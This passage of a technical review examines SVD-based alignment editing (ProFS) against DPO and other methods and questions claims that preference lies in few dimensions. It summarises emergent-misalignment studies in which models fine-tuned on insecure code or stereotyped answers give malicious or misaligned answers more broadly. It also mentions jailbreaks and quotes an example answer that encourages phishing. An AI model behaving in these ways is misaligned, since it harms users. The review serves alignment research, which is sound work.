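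The real pairs fit this model less well, because their context parts differ, as in the netball pair. Differences in subject may vary from pair to pair across the 500 pairs, but a difference in register would be consistent. The non-toxic texts tend to read like an encyclopaedia and the toxic ones like online comments, even when they contain nothing offensive. One "toxic" text only recommends some episodes of a series. The factor model has no separate term for a consistent difference in register, so SVD would count it as part of the toxic subspace.

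### The words nearest to each singular vector

To interpret a direction, Uppaal and colleagues take its inner product with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest values. A token's output vector is its row in the final matrix that turns an activation into next-token probabilities. They did this for layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, using 500 samples.

| Direction | Nearest words | Their interpretation |
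|---|---|---|
| μ | Punctuation, "and", "the", "in" | Frequent words |
| v₁ | Obscenities and sexual insults | Toxic |
| v₂ | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" | Toxic |
| v₃ | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement", "Brief" | Topic |
| v₄ | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" | Topic |

This supports keeping two directions at that layer. A different set of 500 samples gave nearly the same lists. At layer 16, however, the third direction also seems toxic, with words such as "genitals" and "illegally". An edit with *k* = 2 doesn't remove it. The second direction at layer 14 is only partly toxic. Its words include the informal "really" and "kinda", as expected if the direction includes the difference in register.

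The tokens closest to the top direction depend on the layer. Duan and colleagues (2025) examined them across GPT-2 and found obscenities mainly in the middle layers. In the first layer, the closest tokens are fragments and words such as "Painter" and "proper", and in the last they are single letters and punctuation. Duan and colleagues conclude that extracting a subspace separately at each layer is unreliable. This is a fair objection to ProFS, which edits GPT-2 up to the last layer and may remove something other than toxicity there.

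Their evidence from Qwen3-0.6B is weaker. They count layers 12 and 27 as failures because the nearest tokens include "ratified", "municip", "Conference" and "Historic". These look like encyclopaedia words, which belong to the non-toxic side of the data. The sign of each SVD vector is arbitrary, so the opposite ends of these directions may well be toxic, and ProFS removes both ends whichever sign SVD returns.

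### Toxicity on GPT-2 medium

The main experiments use GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). To measure toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are known to elicit toxic text and scored the continuations with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. To measure side effects, they used the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

The unedited model had a toxicity of 48.0% and a perplexity of 29.7. ProFS with 500 pairs reduced toxicity to 26.8%, averaged over three samples of pairs, and raised perplexity to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced toxicity to about 36%, with a perplexity of 29.9. ProFS reduced toxicity by nearly twice as much as DPO, but it raised perplexity by 9%, compared with less than 1% for DPO.

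ProFS needs few pairs to reduce toxicity, which was 40.7% with five pairs, 30.6% with 50 and 28.6% with 100. DPO barely reduced toxicity with 100 pairs (46.1%) and reached 37.6% with 500. Uppaal and colleagues infer that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data to match ProFS, but their results don't show that it ever would. DPO's toxicity was still 37.6% with 1,000 pairs and only slightly lower with 2,000, so something other than the amount of data seems to limit it. The limit may come from the training settings, which Uppaal and colleagues left at their defaults. Letting DPO move further from the original model might reduce toxicity more while also increasing perplexity more.

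The choice of layers allows a fairer comparison.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 (all) | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing layers 10–20 gave a perplexity close to DPO's and a toxicity about four points lower. ProFS therefore still has an advantage over this DPO baseline at a similar cost, but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest. (The main text of the paper says that editing starts at layer 11 in GPT-2, but the headline toxicity of 26.8% belongs to layers 15–24.)

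Editing layers 1–10 raised the model's toxicity by 27 points. Uppaal and colleagues explain the general pattern by citing evidence that lower layers handle shallow features of text and higher layers handle meaning. The word readings by Duan and colleagues fit this, since the top direction in the earliest layers isn't close to toxic words. That would explain why the edit doesn't reduce toxicity, but not why it increases it. The result shows that the same algebra can make a model worse if the main difference at a layer is not the intended one.

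ProFS does well against methods designed specifically for toxicity but is not the strongest. DExperts, which adjusts next-token probabilities using two additional models, reduced toxicity to 13.9%, but it raised the perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger GPT-2, from 18.5 to 26.4. With ProFS, perplexity was 19.0. Toxification Reversal, which steers attention activations, reduced toxicity to 27.9% without any preference data, but it requires two passes through the model, whereas a model edited with ProFS runs at its usual speed. The ProFS edit took 16 seconds with 500 pairs on one graphics card, compared with 187 seconds for DPO.

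### Flipped labels

To test robustness to labelling errors, Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in a growing share of 500 pairs. The table shows the resulting toxicity.

| Pairs with flipped labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.6% | 42.1% | 44.6% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| ProFS | 26.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 28.2% |

DPO lost all its benefit when 40% of the labels were flipped, and at 50% it left the model more toxic than the original. ProFS hardly changed, as the algebra of label flips predicts, and its small rise in toxicity at the end is within the variation between runs.

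Uppaal and colleagues note that flipping all the labels does not change how ProFS behaves. Someone who labelled the toxic texts as preferred would therefore still get a less toxic model. This is convenient for toxicity, where removing the contrast is roughly what people want. It would be a drawback when the aim is to get more of one of two styles.

The experiment doesn't test how ProFS copes with many pairs in which neither text is toxic.

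### Skipping the mean projection

The 9.9% toxicity that GPT-2 reached without the step that projects out μ is not a real improvement, because the text became incoherent. The edited model continued "Bloody" with "Sunday" and then a repeated fragment of computer code, and "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and what looks like a garbled species name. A toxicity classifier will tend to give nonsense a low score, so the score is meaningful only if the text stays readable. The model still completed "Holy" with an obscenity, while the version with the projection completed it with the name of a medical school.

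The result fits the numerical example, where the frequent-word axis came first in the singular value decomposition of the raw differences. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are very sensitive to the choice of singular vectors.

### Broader preferences

ProFS can also use pairs that contrast good and bad answers in general. Uppaal and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini compared each altered model's answers with the original model's. The ProFS model won 78.2% of its comparisons, and the DPO model won 74.1%.

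The win rates show that both methods changed the answers in a way the judge preferred. The 4.1-point gap between them is less informative, because it would take about 800 test prompts to distinguish it from chance if the two rates were independent. Because GPT-4 wrote all the preferred answers, the difference vectors contain its style as well as its helpfulness. ProFS only removes directions, so it can't add that style, and its wins must come from suppressing something the judge rates lower.

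Two examples from a related test on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset show what this may look like. In the first, the user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network without permission. The original model warned against it and then began to list the steps, while the edited model replied that it can't be done, which is clearly safer. In the second, the user asks for help with a phishing website that imitates a bank. The original model said that this is impossible and gave a confused explanation about encryption. The edited model also began with "You can't" but then added, in increasingly long sentences, that you can try, will probably succeed and will probably get caught. The judge preferred the edited answer here too, although it is hardly safer or more helpful.

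On this dataset, ProFS won an average of about 74% of comparisons across 19 kinds of harm, ranging from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 prompts per category. With so few prompts, most differences between categories would be too small to interpret.

The edit does not delete the model's knowledge of toxic language. After an edit based on the toxicity pairs, Mistral 7B could still describe the origin of a swear word and explain why slurs cause harm. The edit also mostly preserved general ability. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 64.2 to 63.6, and the largest drop was from 74.0 to 71.0 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. DPO instead raised the average to 65.3.

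### The link to the first DPO step

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS is a denoised version of a single DPO step. Their argument starts from the DPO loss:

L = −average of log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the text to make more likely and y⁻ the text to make less likely. The model being trained assigns the probability π, and the original model assigns π_ref. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start of training the two models are identical, so the expression inside σ is zero. The derivative of −log σ(z) at zero is −1/2, which gives

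∇L = −(β/2) × average of [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

(The paper leaves out the factor of 1/2, which only rescales the step.)

The next stage replaces the transformer with a much simpler model, in which a single matrix *W* connects an activation *x* to the next word *y*:

π(y | x) = exp(w_yᵀWx) / Z(x)

The vector w_y is the output vector of word *y*, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to *W* gives

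∇log π(y | x) = (w_y − w̄(x))xᵀ

where w̄(x) is the average of all output vectors, weighted by their words' probabilities. Uppaal and colleagues treat the w̄ terms as cancelling between the two texts. Each pair then contributes w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ to the gradient, up to a constant. Inserting the factor model turns this into

(a⁺w⁺ − a⁻w⁻)μᵀ + w⁺(Bf)ᵀ + (w⁺ − w⁻)(B̃f̃)ᵀ + noise

The toxic part Bf is present, but so are frequent words, context and noise. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that a DPO step removes the toxic directions in a noisy way, and that ProFS does it more cleanly by first isolating them with SVD. (Their derivation puts the toxic text in the place of the text that DPO makes more likely. Correcting this reverses the sign of the step but doesn't change the directions involved.)

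The derivation has two gaps. The w̄ terms generally cancel only if x⁺ and x⁻ are equal, as they are when two different words follow the same prompt. The pair then contributes (w⁺ − w⁻)xᵀ, and SVD has no activation difference to analyse. If the activations differ, as ProFS requires, the w̄ terms remain.

The other gap is that the derivation implies an edit on the input side of *W*, but ProFS edits the output side. In the expression above, the toxic part is on the right, so removing it would mean replacing *W* with W(I − P). ProFS uses (I − P)W instead.

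A simpler argument gives a better reason to expect a connection. The output side of the gradient contains w⁺ − w⁻, the difference between the output vectors of the two words. If one word is an obscenity, its output vector has a large inner product with the first singular vector, as the word readings show. The output side of the gradient should therefore have a sizeable component in the toxic subspace, and this is the side that ProFS edits.

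Uppaal and colleagues measured the overlap on that side. They computed the first DPO gradient *G* for the MLP output matrices from 8, 32 and 128 pairs, and divided the size of *PG* by the size of *G*. The ratio was well above that of a random matrix, and was higher in later layers and with more pairs. For a random matrix with GPT-2 medium's 1,024 activation dimensions and *k* = 2, the ratio would be about √(2/1024), or 0.04. The ratio uses unsquared sizes, so even a value of 0.3 would mean that only 9% of the gradient's squared size lies in the toxic subspace.

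The overlap therefore shows that DPO's first step changes the toxic directions much more than chance would predict. It doesn't show that most of the step lies in those directions, or that the step removes them as a projection does. It also applies only to the start of training, because the model's predictions and each pair's weight in the gradient then change, so later steps may move in other directions.

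Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with full DPO training in a different way. They replaced layers of the original GPT-2, from layer 11 upwards, with the corresponding layers of a fully trained DPO model, and measured how the probabilities of individual words changed. Each additional layer made toxic words a little less likely and frequent words a little more likely. ProFS produced a similar pattern, with stronger effects in the later layers. This similarity doesn't show that the two methods work the same way, because any method that makes toxic words less likely has to make other words more likely, and frequent words are obvious candidates.

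The flipped-label experiment is evidence against a close equivalence between ProFS and DPO. Flipping a pair's label reverses its contribution to the first DPO gradient, so when half the labels are wrong, the contributions cancel on average. A less noisy estimate of that average would also be close to zero, yet the ProFS edit stays almost the same. ProFS finds directions in which the pairs differ strongly, regardless of sign, while a DPO step follows the average difference. The two methods agree when the largest differences also have a consistent sign, as in the strong-contrast example, and toxicity data may be such a case.

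### Tests on newer models

The original experiments used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the larger Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B and GPT-J 6B, which are also old and small by current standards. Duan and colleagues ran the most useful later test, comparing ProFS and DPO with their own method, GLOSS, on more recent models. Like ProFS, GLOSS extracts candidate directions at each layer. It then keeps those whose nearest words overlap most with a list of bad words and combines them into one subspace, which it removes from all the edited layers. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by perplexity.

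| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.392 / 11.3 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.292 / 9.9 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.275 / 10.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.291 / 15.2 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |

ProFS reduced toxicity by 30% to 52% on these models, compared with 44% on GPT-2 medium. It again used 500 pairs, while DPO used 2,000. But its advantage over DPO was less consistent. ProFS had lower toxicity than DPO on three of the four models, and on only two with a second set of prompts.

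The side effects were larger than on GPT-2. Perplexity rose by between 11% and 19%, more than with DPO in every case. The text also became more repetitive. Llama 3.1's score for variety in short word sequences fell from 5.44 to 4.24 after ProFS, compared with 5.28 after DPO, and the gap was similar for Gemma 2.

Duan and colleagues have an interest in showing that GLOSS beats ProFS, and they chose the settings for both. But one of their controls supports the idea behind both methods. Removing a random subspace the same size as the GLOSS subspace left toxicity almost unchanged on all four models, although perplexity rose. The reduction in toxicity therefore depends on which directions the edit removes, not just on damage to the model.

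Self-examination, in which the model checks its own answer for harmful content and tries again if necessary, did about as well as ProFS without editing the weights. Toxicity was between 0.24 and 0.28 on all four models, lower than with ProFS on two of them, and perplexity hardly changed. Unlike ProFS, self-examination requires extra computation for every answer.

Other recent work adds little direct evidence. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, present ProFS as the representative method for editing weights without training. They tested other methods on Llama and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, but left out weight editing because it mainly targets toxic language, which they consider outside their focus on safety.

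*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ProFS reduced toxicity and successful jailbreaks, though slightly less than the paper's own method, a separate model that rewrites toxic text. It also argues that errors in the classifiers used to label toxic text would carry over into the edit. The flipped-label experiment partly answers this objection, because swapping the two texts in a pair makes almost no difference. But if a classifier misses a whole kind of toxicity, such as polite insults, the pairs will not contain that contrast and SVD cannot find it.

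## How many dimensions the subspace has

SVD of *K* pairs can return up to *K* directions with nonzero singular values, so researchers must decide how many to include in the alignment subspace. ProFS keeps two directions per layer for GPT-2 and ten for larger models, while the AlignEZ papers give no number.

### Ways to count dimensions

One definition of rank is the smallest *k* for which the energy share of the first *k* singular vectors, their part of the summed squared singular values, reaches a chosen threshold. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a study of activations in trained networks, reports this number for thresholds of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%. It also reports the participation ratio, which needs no threshold:

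(s₁² + s₂² + …)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …)

If *k* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly *k*.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose the squared singular values of a difference matrix are 50, 10 and forty values of 1, for a total of 100.

| Measure | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 50% of the energy | 1 |
| 60% of the energy | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 3.8 |
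| 90% of the energy | 32 |
| 95% of the energy | 37 |

A claim that preference is low-dimensional therefore means little unless it comes with the measure and the threshold.

### How ProFS chooses the number

A classic method is the scree plot, which shows the singular values in descending order. The analyst looks for an elbow, where the steep drop levels off, and keeps the directions before it. In the example above, the elbow comes after the second value. Real singular values often decline gradually, without a clear elbow. Uppaal and colleagues consider the method subjective and inaccurate in high dimensions.

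Uppaal and colleagues began with ScreeNot, a statistical method published by Donoho and colleagues in 2023. It estimates how many singular values to keep for the best low-rank approximation of noisy data, and the user must set an upper limit on that number. Uppaal and colleagues set the limit at 10 because they expected the toxic information to lie in the top few directions. They then ran ScreeNot at each layer on the singular values from 50 pairs. It mostly returned 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5. These estimates are well below 10, so the limit probably did not lower them.

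Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that ScreeNot does not directly estimate the rank of the toxic subspace. A good approximation of the data has to include every large difference between the texts, whether or not it concerns toxicity. They used ScreeNot's estimates only to narrow the range of *k* for cross-validation, which tries each candidate value on part of the data and compares the results on the rest.

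The final value of 2 for GPT-2 matches ScreeNot's estimate, but the value of 10 for the larger models is twice the highest estimate the paper mentions. The paper does not state which models the estimates came from or which score the cross-validation optimised. Ten is also the upper limit set for ScreeNot, so if the cross-validation also stopped at 10, a larger value might have done better.

Cross-validation finds how many directions are worth removing, which depends on the side effects of removing them as well as on toxicity. If the model hardly uses a direction, removing it changes little, so several values of *k* may score about equally well. The value of 10 is therefore weak evidence that toxicity has ten dimensions in Mistral 7B.

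### How accurately SVD recovers the subspace

Even with the right *k*, noise can tilt the singular vectors away from the true toxic directions. Uppaal and colleagues bound this error using theorems by Davis and Kahan (1970) and Wedin (1972) on how noise rotates singular vectors. In their factor model, the difference matrix after projecting out μ is a signal plus noise:

T = F(B\*)ᵀ + G

The columns of B\* are the toxic directions without any part along μ, *F* lists how much of each direction every pair contains, and *G* is the noise. If *P* projects onto the subspace that SVD finds and P\* onto the true one, then

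‖P − P\*‖ ≤ C ‖G‖ / σₖ

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix, *C* is a constant that depends on *k*, and σₖ is the *k*th singular value of the signal. The left side is the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. The bound is small when the weakest toxic direction is much stronger than the noise in any single direction.

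To see how it depends on the number of pairs, Uppaal and colleagues take *k* = 1 and assume that every entry of *G* is an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1. The size of the noise is then at most about √K + √d. If every pair contains the same toxic vector, of length *b*, the signal's singular value is b√K, and the ratio of noise to signal is

(√K + √d) / (b√K) = (1 + √(d/K)) / b

With 4,096 activation dimensions, the ratio is 10.1/b for 50 pairs and 3.9/b for 500. A toxic vector of length b = 20 gives ratios of 0.50 and 0.19. This is encouraging, because SVD can find a contrast less than a third as long as a typical noise vector, which has length 64 in this model. But the paper gives no value for *C*, so we can't convert the ratio into an angle.

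Uppaal and colleagues expect the error to fall as *d* grows too. This assumes that the toxic vector's length grows in proportion to √d, as it would if toxicity affected every entry of the activation about equally. If the length stays the same, a larger *d* makes the ratio worse.

The assumption that noise is independent and Gaussian matters more. Such noise spreads evenly over all directions, but differences in length, register or subject are likely to lie along a few. In the weak-contrast example, where the length axis held 90% of the energy, the noise has a singular value of 6 and the signal has one of 2. The noise-to-signal ratio is 3, so the bound guarantees nothing, however many pairs of this kind there are.

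### Agreement between samples

Uppaal and colleagues also checked directly whether different samples give the same subspace. They took the projection matrix from one run with 500 pairs as a control and compared it with the matrices from two other runs, one with 50 pairs and one with 500. Their measure was

‖P P_control‖_F / ‖P_control‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They describe the agreement as very high for both runs, and as close to zero for a random Gaussian matrix with the same mean and variance as the control.

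For two subspaces with the same number of dimensions, the square of this measure is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. With *k* = 2, a sample that recovers one direction perfectly and misses the other completely would score √(1/2), or 0.71, so a moderately high score could occur even when a whole direction is lost. The random comparison is also easy to exceed, because two random planes in GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions would score only about 0.04. The angles themselves would be more informative.

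The results of the edit suggest that using 50 pairs gives roughly the right subspace, but less reliably than using 500. The standard deviation of GPT-2's toxicity across three runs was 3.5 percentage points with 50 pairs and 0.9 with 500.

A direction's stability across samples is not evidence that it represents toxicity. All the samples came from the same dataset, in which preferred and dispreferred texts also differ consistently in register. A direction for register would therefore recur in every sample as reliably as one for toxicity.

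### Why noise can look low-dimensional

A high energy share can result from having few pairs. With ten pairs, the top ten directions always contain 100% of the energy, even if the activations are random numbers.

If 50 pairs of activations were independent Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, all the energy in their differences would lie in 50 directions. An even spread would put 20% of the energy in any ten of them, but SVD ranks the strongest directions first, so the top ten would contain about 23%. The table shows how this share changes with the number of pairs, and how much of the energy in new pairs of noise the same ten directions would capture.

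| Pairs of pure noise | Energy share of the top 10, same pairs | Energy share of those 10, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.24% |
| 50 | about 23% | 0.24% |
| 500 | about 3.5% | 0.24% |

The last column is 10/4096, the share of the energy that any ten directions hold in noise with no preferred direction. A report that ten of 4,096 dimensions capture 23% of the energy is unimpressive at 50 pairs, because pure noise would give the same figure.

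A claim of low dimension therefore needs comparisons, such as with random data that has the same number of rows and columns as the difference matrix. If some entries of the activations vary much more than others, the random data should match those variances, because a few highly variable entries can produce a high energy share by themselves.

A stricter test is to find the subspace with some pairs and compute its energy share in held-out pairs, where accidental differences in the first set no longer help. No subspace of rank *k* can capture more of the held-out energy than the top *k* singular vectors of the held-out pairs, so their share is the maximum. *From Weights to Words* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for preference models, dividing the variance that a set of directions captures in difference vectors by the most that any subspace of the same rank could capture. A ratio near 1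 on held-out pairs would show that the subspace generalises, although a nuisance such as length can generalise too.

The third comparison shuffles the pairs, matching each preferred answer with the dispreferred answer to a different query. The answers and the mean difference stay the same, but subtraction no longer cancels the topic. In this report's first numerical example, queries A and B both had the difference (3, 4), so one direction contained all the energy. Swapping their dispreferred answers gives the differences (15, −5) and (−9, 13). Their mean is still (3, 4), but the first singular vector is now (0.8, −0.6), with 90% of the energy. This vector separates the two topics and is orthogonal to the preference contrast.

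The shuffled matrix still looks low-dimensional because the topics differ along one direction. If real and shuffled pairs give similar energy shares, the low dimension may be a general property of the model's activations rather than a result of preference.

Shuffling the labels within pairs would not work as a baseline for the energy share. Swapping the two texts of a pair leaves every singular value unchanged, so the share would be the same with random labels as with real ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses random labels to test a difference in averages, which is sensible. It found that the activations of preferred and dispreferred answers mostly overlap but have distinct averages, and that the averages coincide when the labels are random.

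### Measurements on models before and after training

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that alignment, or its loss, occupies few dimensions. Most of them apply SVD to something other than the differences within preference pairs.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They recorded activations before and after training, at the position of the first generated token, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the new activation from the old one:

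new activation ≈ Wx + b

Pan and colleagues then applied SVD to *W* − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and counted the components needed to reach an energy threshold. After supervised training on example answers, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers at every threshold they tried. The number peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO, the number was still rising at the last layer. They suggest that DPO's preference pairs lead to more varied outputs.

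This supports the idea that safety training changes activations along few directions, but the count leaves out part of the change. The term *b* can absorb a shift that is the same for every input, and the SVD does not include *b*. The energy is also computed from W − I alone, so it gives equal weight to input directions along which real activations are large and those along which they are small.

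*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used 80 preference pairs from Anthropic and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one from before instruction training and one from after. Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the untrained version with those from the trained version, and measured how much this widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The average effect was 160.3 with the trained version's full activations and 161.6 with only their top four SVD components.

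According to the text, these four components hold about 15% of the variance. If so, a subspace with little of the variance can produce nearly all of the effect. But the table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If that means the four components hold 98.6% of the variance, it is unsurprising that they reproduce the effect. The result also comes from just one pair of small models.

### Models made worse by narrow fine-tuning

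Two other studies concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious advice.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that such training wears away the model's earlier alignment instead of creating new behaviour. The study covers three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model and a version trained further on insecure code. The SVD uses only the first two. For each text, Giordani subtracted the base model's final-layer activation from the instruction-trained model's, then stacked the differences into a matrix and extracted its top singular vectors. Giordani built one matrix from insecure code and another from toxic answers to chat questions.

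Giordani compared the top three directions from each matrix, and the top five in an appendix, but did not report their share of the energy. The second direction for insecure code was very similar to the first direction for toxic answers. This may explain why damage in one domain spreads to the other, but it does not measure how many dimensions alignment has.

A further comparison weakens the interpretation. When Giordani replaced the toxic answers with refusals to the same questions, the direction that had matched most strongly now had the most negative cosine. Giordani takes this as evidence that the direction distinguishes harmful answers from refusals. But SVD leaves the sign of each singular vector arbitrary, so a negative cosine means the same as a positive one of equal size. The result therefore shows only that both toxic answers and refusals produce the direction. The direction could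 instead reflect a general effect of instruction training, such as a conversational style.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports an energy share. Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Another model then scored its answers to unrelated questions about images for misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score, counting only the worst of three answers to each question, rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

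In an SVD of 2,560 samples of the fine-tuned model's last-token activations on misaligned responses, the top ten components held 60–70% of the energy. Sampling noise can't explain this. In 2,560 samples of Gaussian noise with 2,560 dimensions, the size of Gemma3-4B's activations, the top ten components would hold only about 1.5% of the energy.

A more plausible explanation is that the model's activations have a high energy share whatever the response. Gulati and Raval do not subtract a matching activation or remove the average, so the components can include everything the responses have in common, such as frequent words and answer format. The first component may be little more than the average activation, as it is in GPT-2. Gulati and Raval do not give the original model's energy share on the same questions, which would be a useful comparison.

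The results for the image encoder also point to this explanation. Most of the energy in the encoder's activations lay in fewer than five dimensions, compared with 10 to 15 in the language layers. But the encoder processes only the image, so its activations are the same whether the answer is misaligned or harmless. Fine-tuning may have changed the encoder, but SVD of its activations alone can't separate that change from the way it normally represents images.

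Gulati and Raval did not test whether removing the ten components restores good behaviour. Instead, they steered the model with a single direction, the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. This lowered the misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best.

The table shows what each study gave to SVD.

| Study | Model | What SVD factors | Reported dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
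| Uppaal and colleagues | GPT-2 medium and larger models | Toxic minus non-toxic text, same model | ScreeNot mostly 2 or 3; final values 2 and 10 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fitted change from before to after safety training | 1 in the first ten layers, more around layer 20 |
| Chaudhury | Llama-3.2-1B | Activations of the trained model | 4 reproduce the effect on preferences |
| Giordani | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Instruction-trained minus base model, same text | Top 3 and top 5 compared; no energy share |
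| Gulati and Raval | Gemma3-4B | Activations of the fine-tuned model on misaligned responses | Top 10 hold 60–70% |

Neither fine-tuning study measures the dimension of preference differences. Giordani decomposes differences between two models on the same text, which cancel the topic more completely than a preference pair does but include everything else that training changed. Gulati and Raval decompose the activations of misaligned responses without subtracting anything. A preference pair contrasts two texts within one model. The difference vectors from many pairs can span many dimensions even if training moved the model along a single direction, because the two answers in a pair may differ in many ways unrelated to that training.

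Of these results, the ScreeNot estimates are the most relevant to preference pairs. They suggest that a few directions stand out from the noise when the two sides of a pair differ in toxicity. Helpfulness covers more kinds of difference, so it may well need more directions.

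## SVD compared with the mean difference, probes and other decompositions

SVD may not be the best way to find the useful direction in a difference matrix, even if a few directions stand out. The mean difference *m* requires only an average, and by definition it contains the part of the contrast that is consistent across pairs. Other methods train a classifier on the activations or decompose a different matrix.

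### The mean difference and linear probes

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the mean difference to the model's activations as it writes. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that, by one measure, no other fixed vector does better. Suppose we add the same vector *v* to the dispreferred activation of every pair. The average squared distance to the matching preferred activation is then

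|m − v|² + total variance of the differences

which is smallest when *v* = *m*. In the weak-contrast example, the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), twice each, so the average squared distance starts at 10. Adding the mean difference (1, 0) lowers it to 9. Adding (0, 3), which lies along the first singular vector, raises it to 19.

The measure is a poor guide to behaviour. In this example, adding (1, 0) removes the whole refusal contrast but barely reduces the squared distance, because most of that distance comes from length.

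The theorem also limits what SVD can contribute to steering. A method that adds the same vector every time uses only one direction, even if that vector combines several singular vectors. A subspace can do more than a single direction only if the edit depends on the activation, as in AlignEZ and ProFS.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from an activation whether the text is preferred, then steers along the probe's weight vector. The original method uses the outputs of selected attention heads, but Im and Li apply it to the residual stream to compare it with CAA.

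A probe treats variation in the opposite way to SVD. Suppose the mean difference is (5, 3), and the differences have variance 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second, with no correlation between the axes. For simplicity, assume that the differences are normally distributed and that the probe distinguishes them from their negatives.

| Method | Entry along axis *i* is proportional to | Direction |
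|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear probe | mᵢ / cᵢ | (1.00, 0.04) |
| Mean difference | mᵢ | (0.86, 0.51) |
| First singular vector | mᵢ / (λ₁ − cᵢ) | (0.72, 0.70) |

Because the pairs vary so much along the second axis, the probe nearly ignores it, while SVD gives it more weight than the mean difference does. Giving that axis little weight makes the probe attractive for classifying texts. The probe is less clearly suitable for steering, since the preferred activations lie further along the second axis on average and steering along the probe's direction hardly moves activations along that axis.

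### Decompositions of other matrices

Representation Engineering, a 2023 framework, includes a reading method called linear artificial tomography (LAT). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes LAT as pooling the activations of both classes and dividing them into random pairs. The method then subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales each difference to length 1, and takes the first principal component of these differences.

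The random order can keep PCA from losing the refusal contrast. Ordinary PCA subtracts the average, which removes that contrast from the strong-contrast example. If we reverse two of the pairs there, the rows become (3, 1), (−3, 1), (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Their average is zero, so PCA finds the refusal axis, which holds 90% of the energy. But about half of all random pairs contain two texts from the same class, which adds variation without any contrast. The two texts in a pair also answer different queries, so the topic doesn't cancel.

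Other papers use the name Representation Engineering (RepE) for different calculations. Im and Li keep the pairs and always subtract the dispreferred activation from the preferred one before PCA. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, subtract the average activation of one class from each activation of the other and take the first right singular vector. A poor result for "RepE" therefore doesn't necessarily apply to SVD of a difference matrix.

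*EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering library that offers two forms of PCA. PCA on pairs centred on their midpoints keeps the consistent contrast, while PCA of the differences can lose it. Both forms choose the sign afterwards by comparing the average projections of the two classes.

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) decomposes covariances instead of differences. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, record three MLP outputs for each query: *h* for the query alone, h⁺ with a positive answer and h⁻ with a negative one. They average the outer products into two matrices:

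Ω⁺ = average of h(h⁺)ᵀ

Ω⁻ = average of h(h⁻)ᵀ

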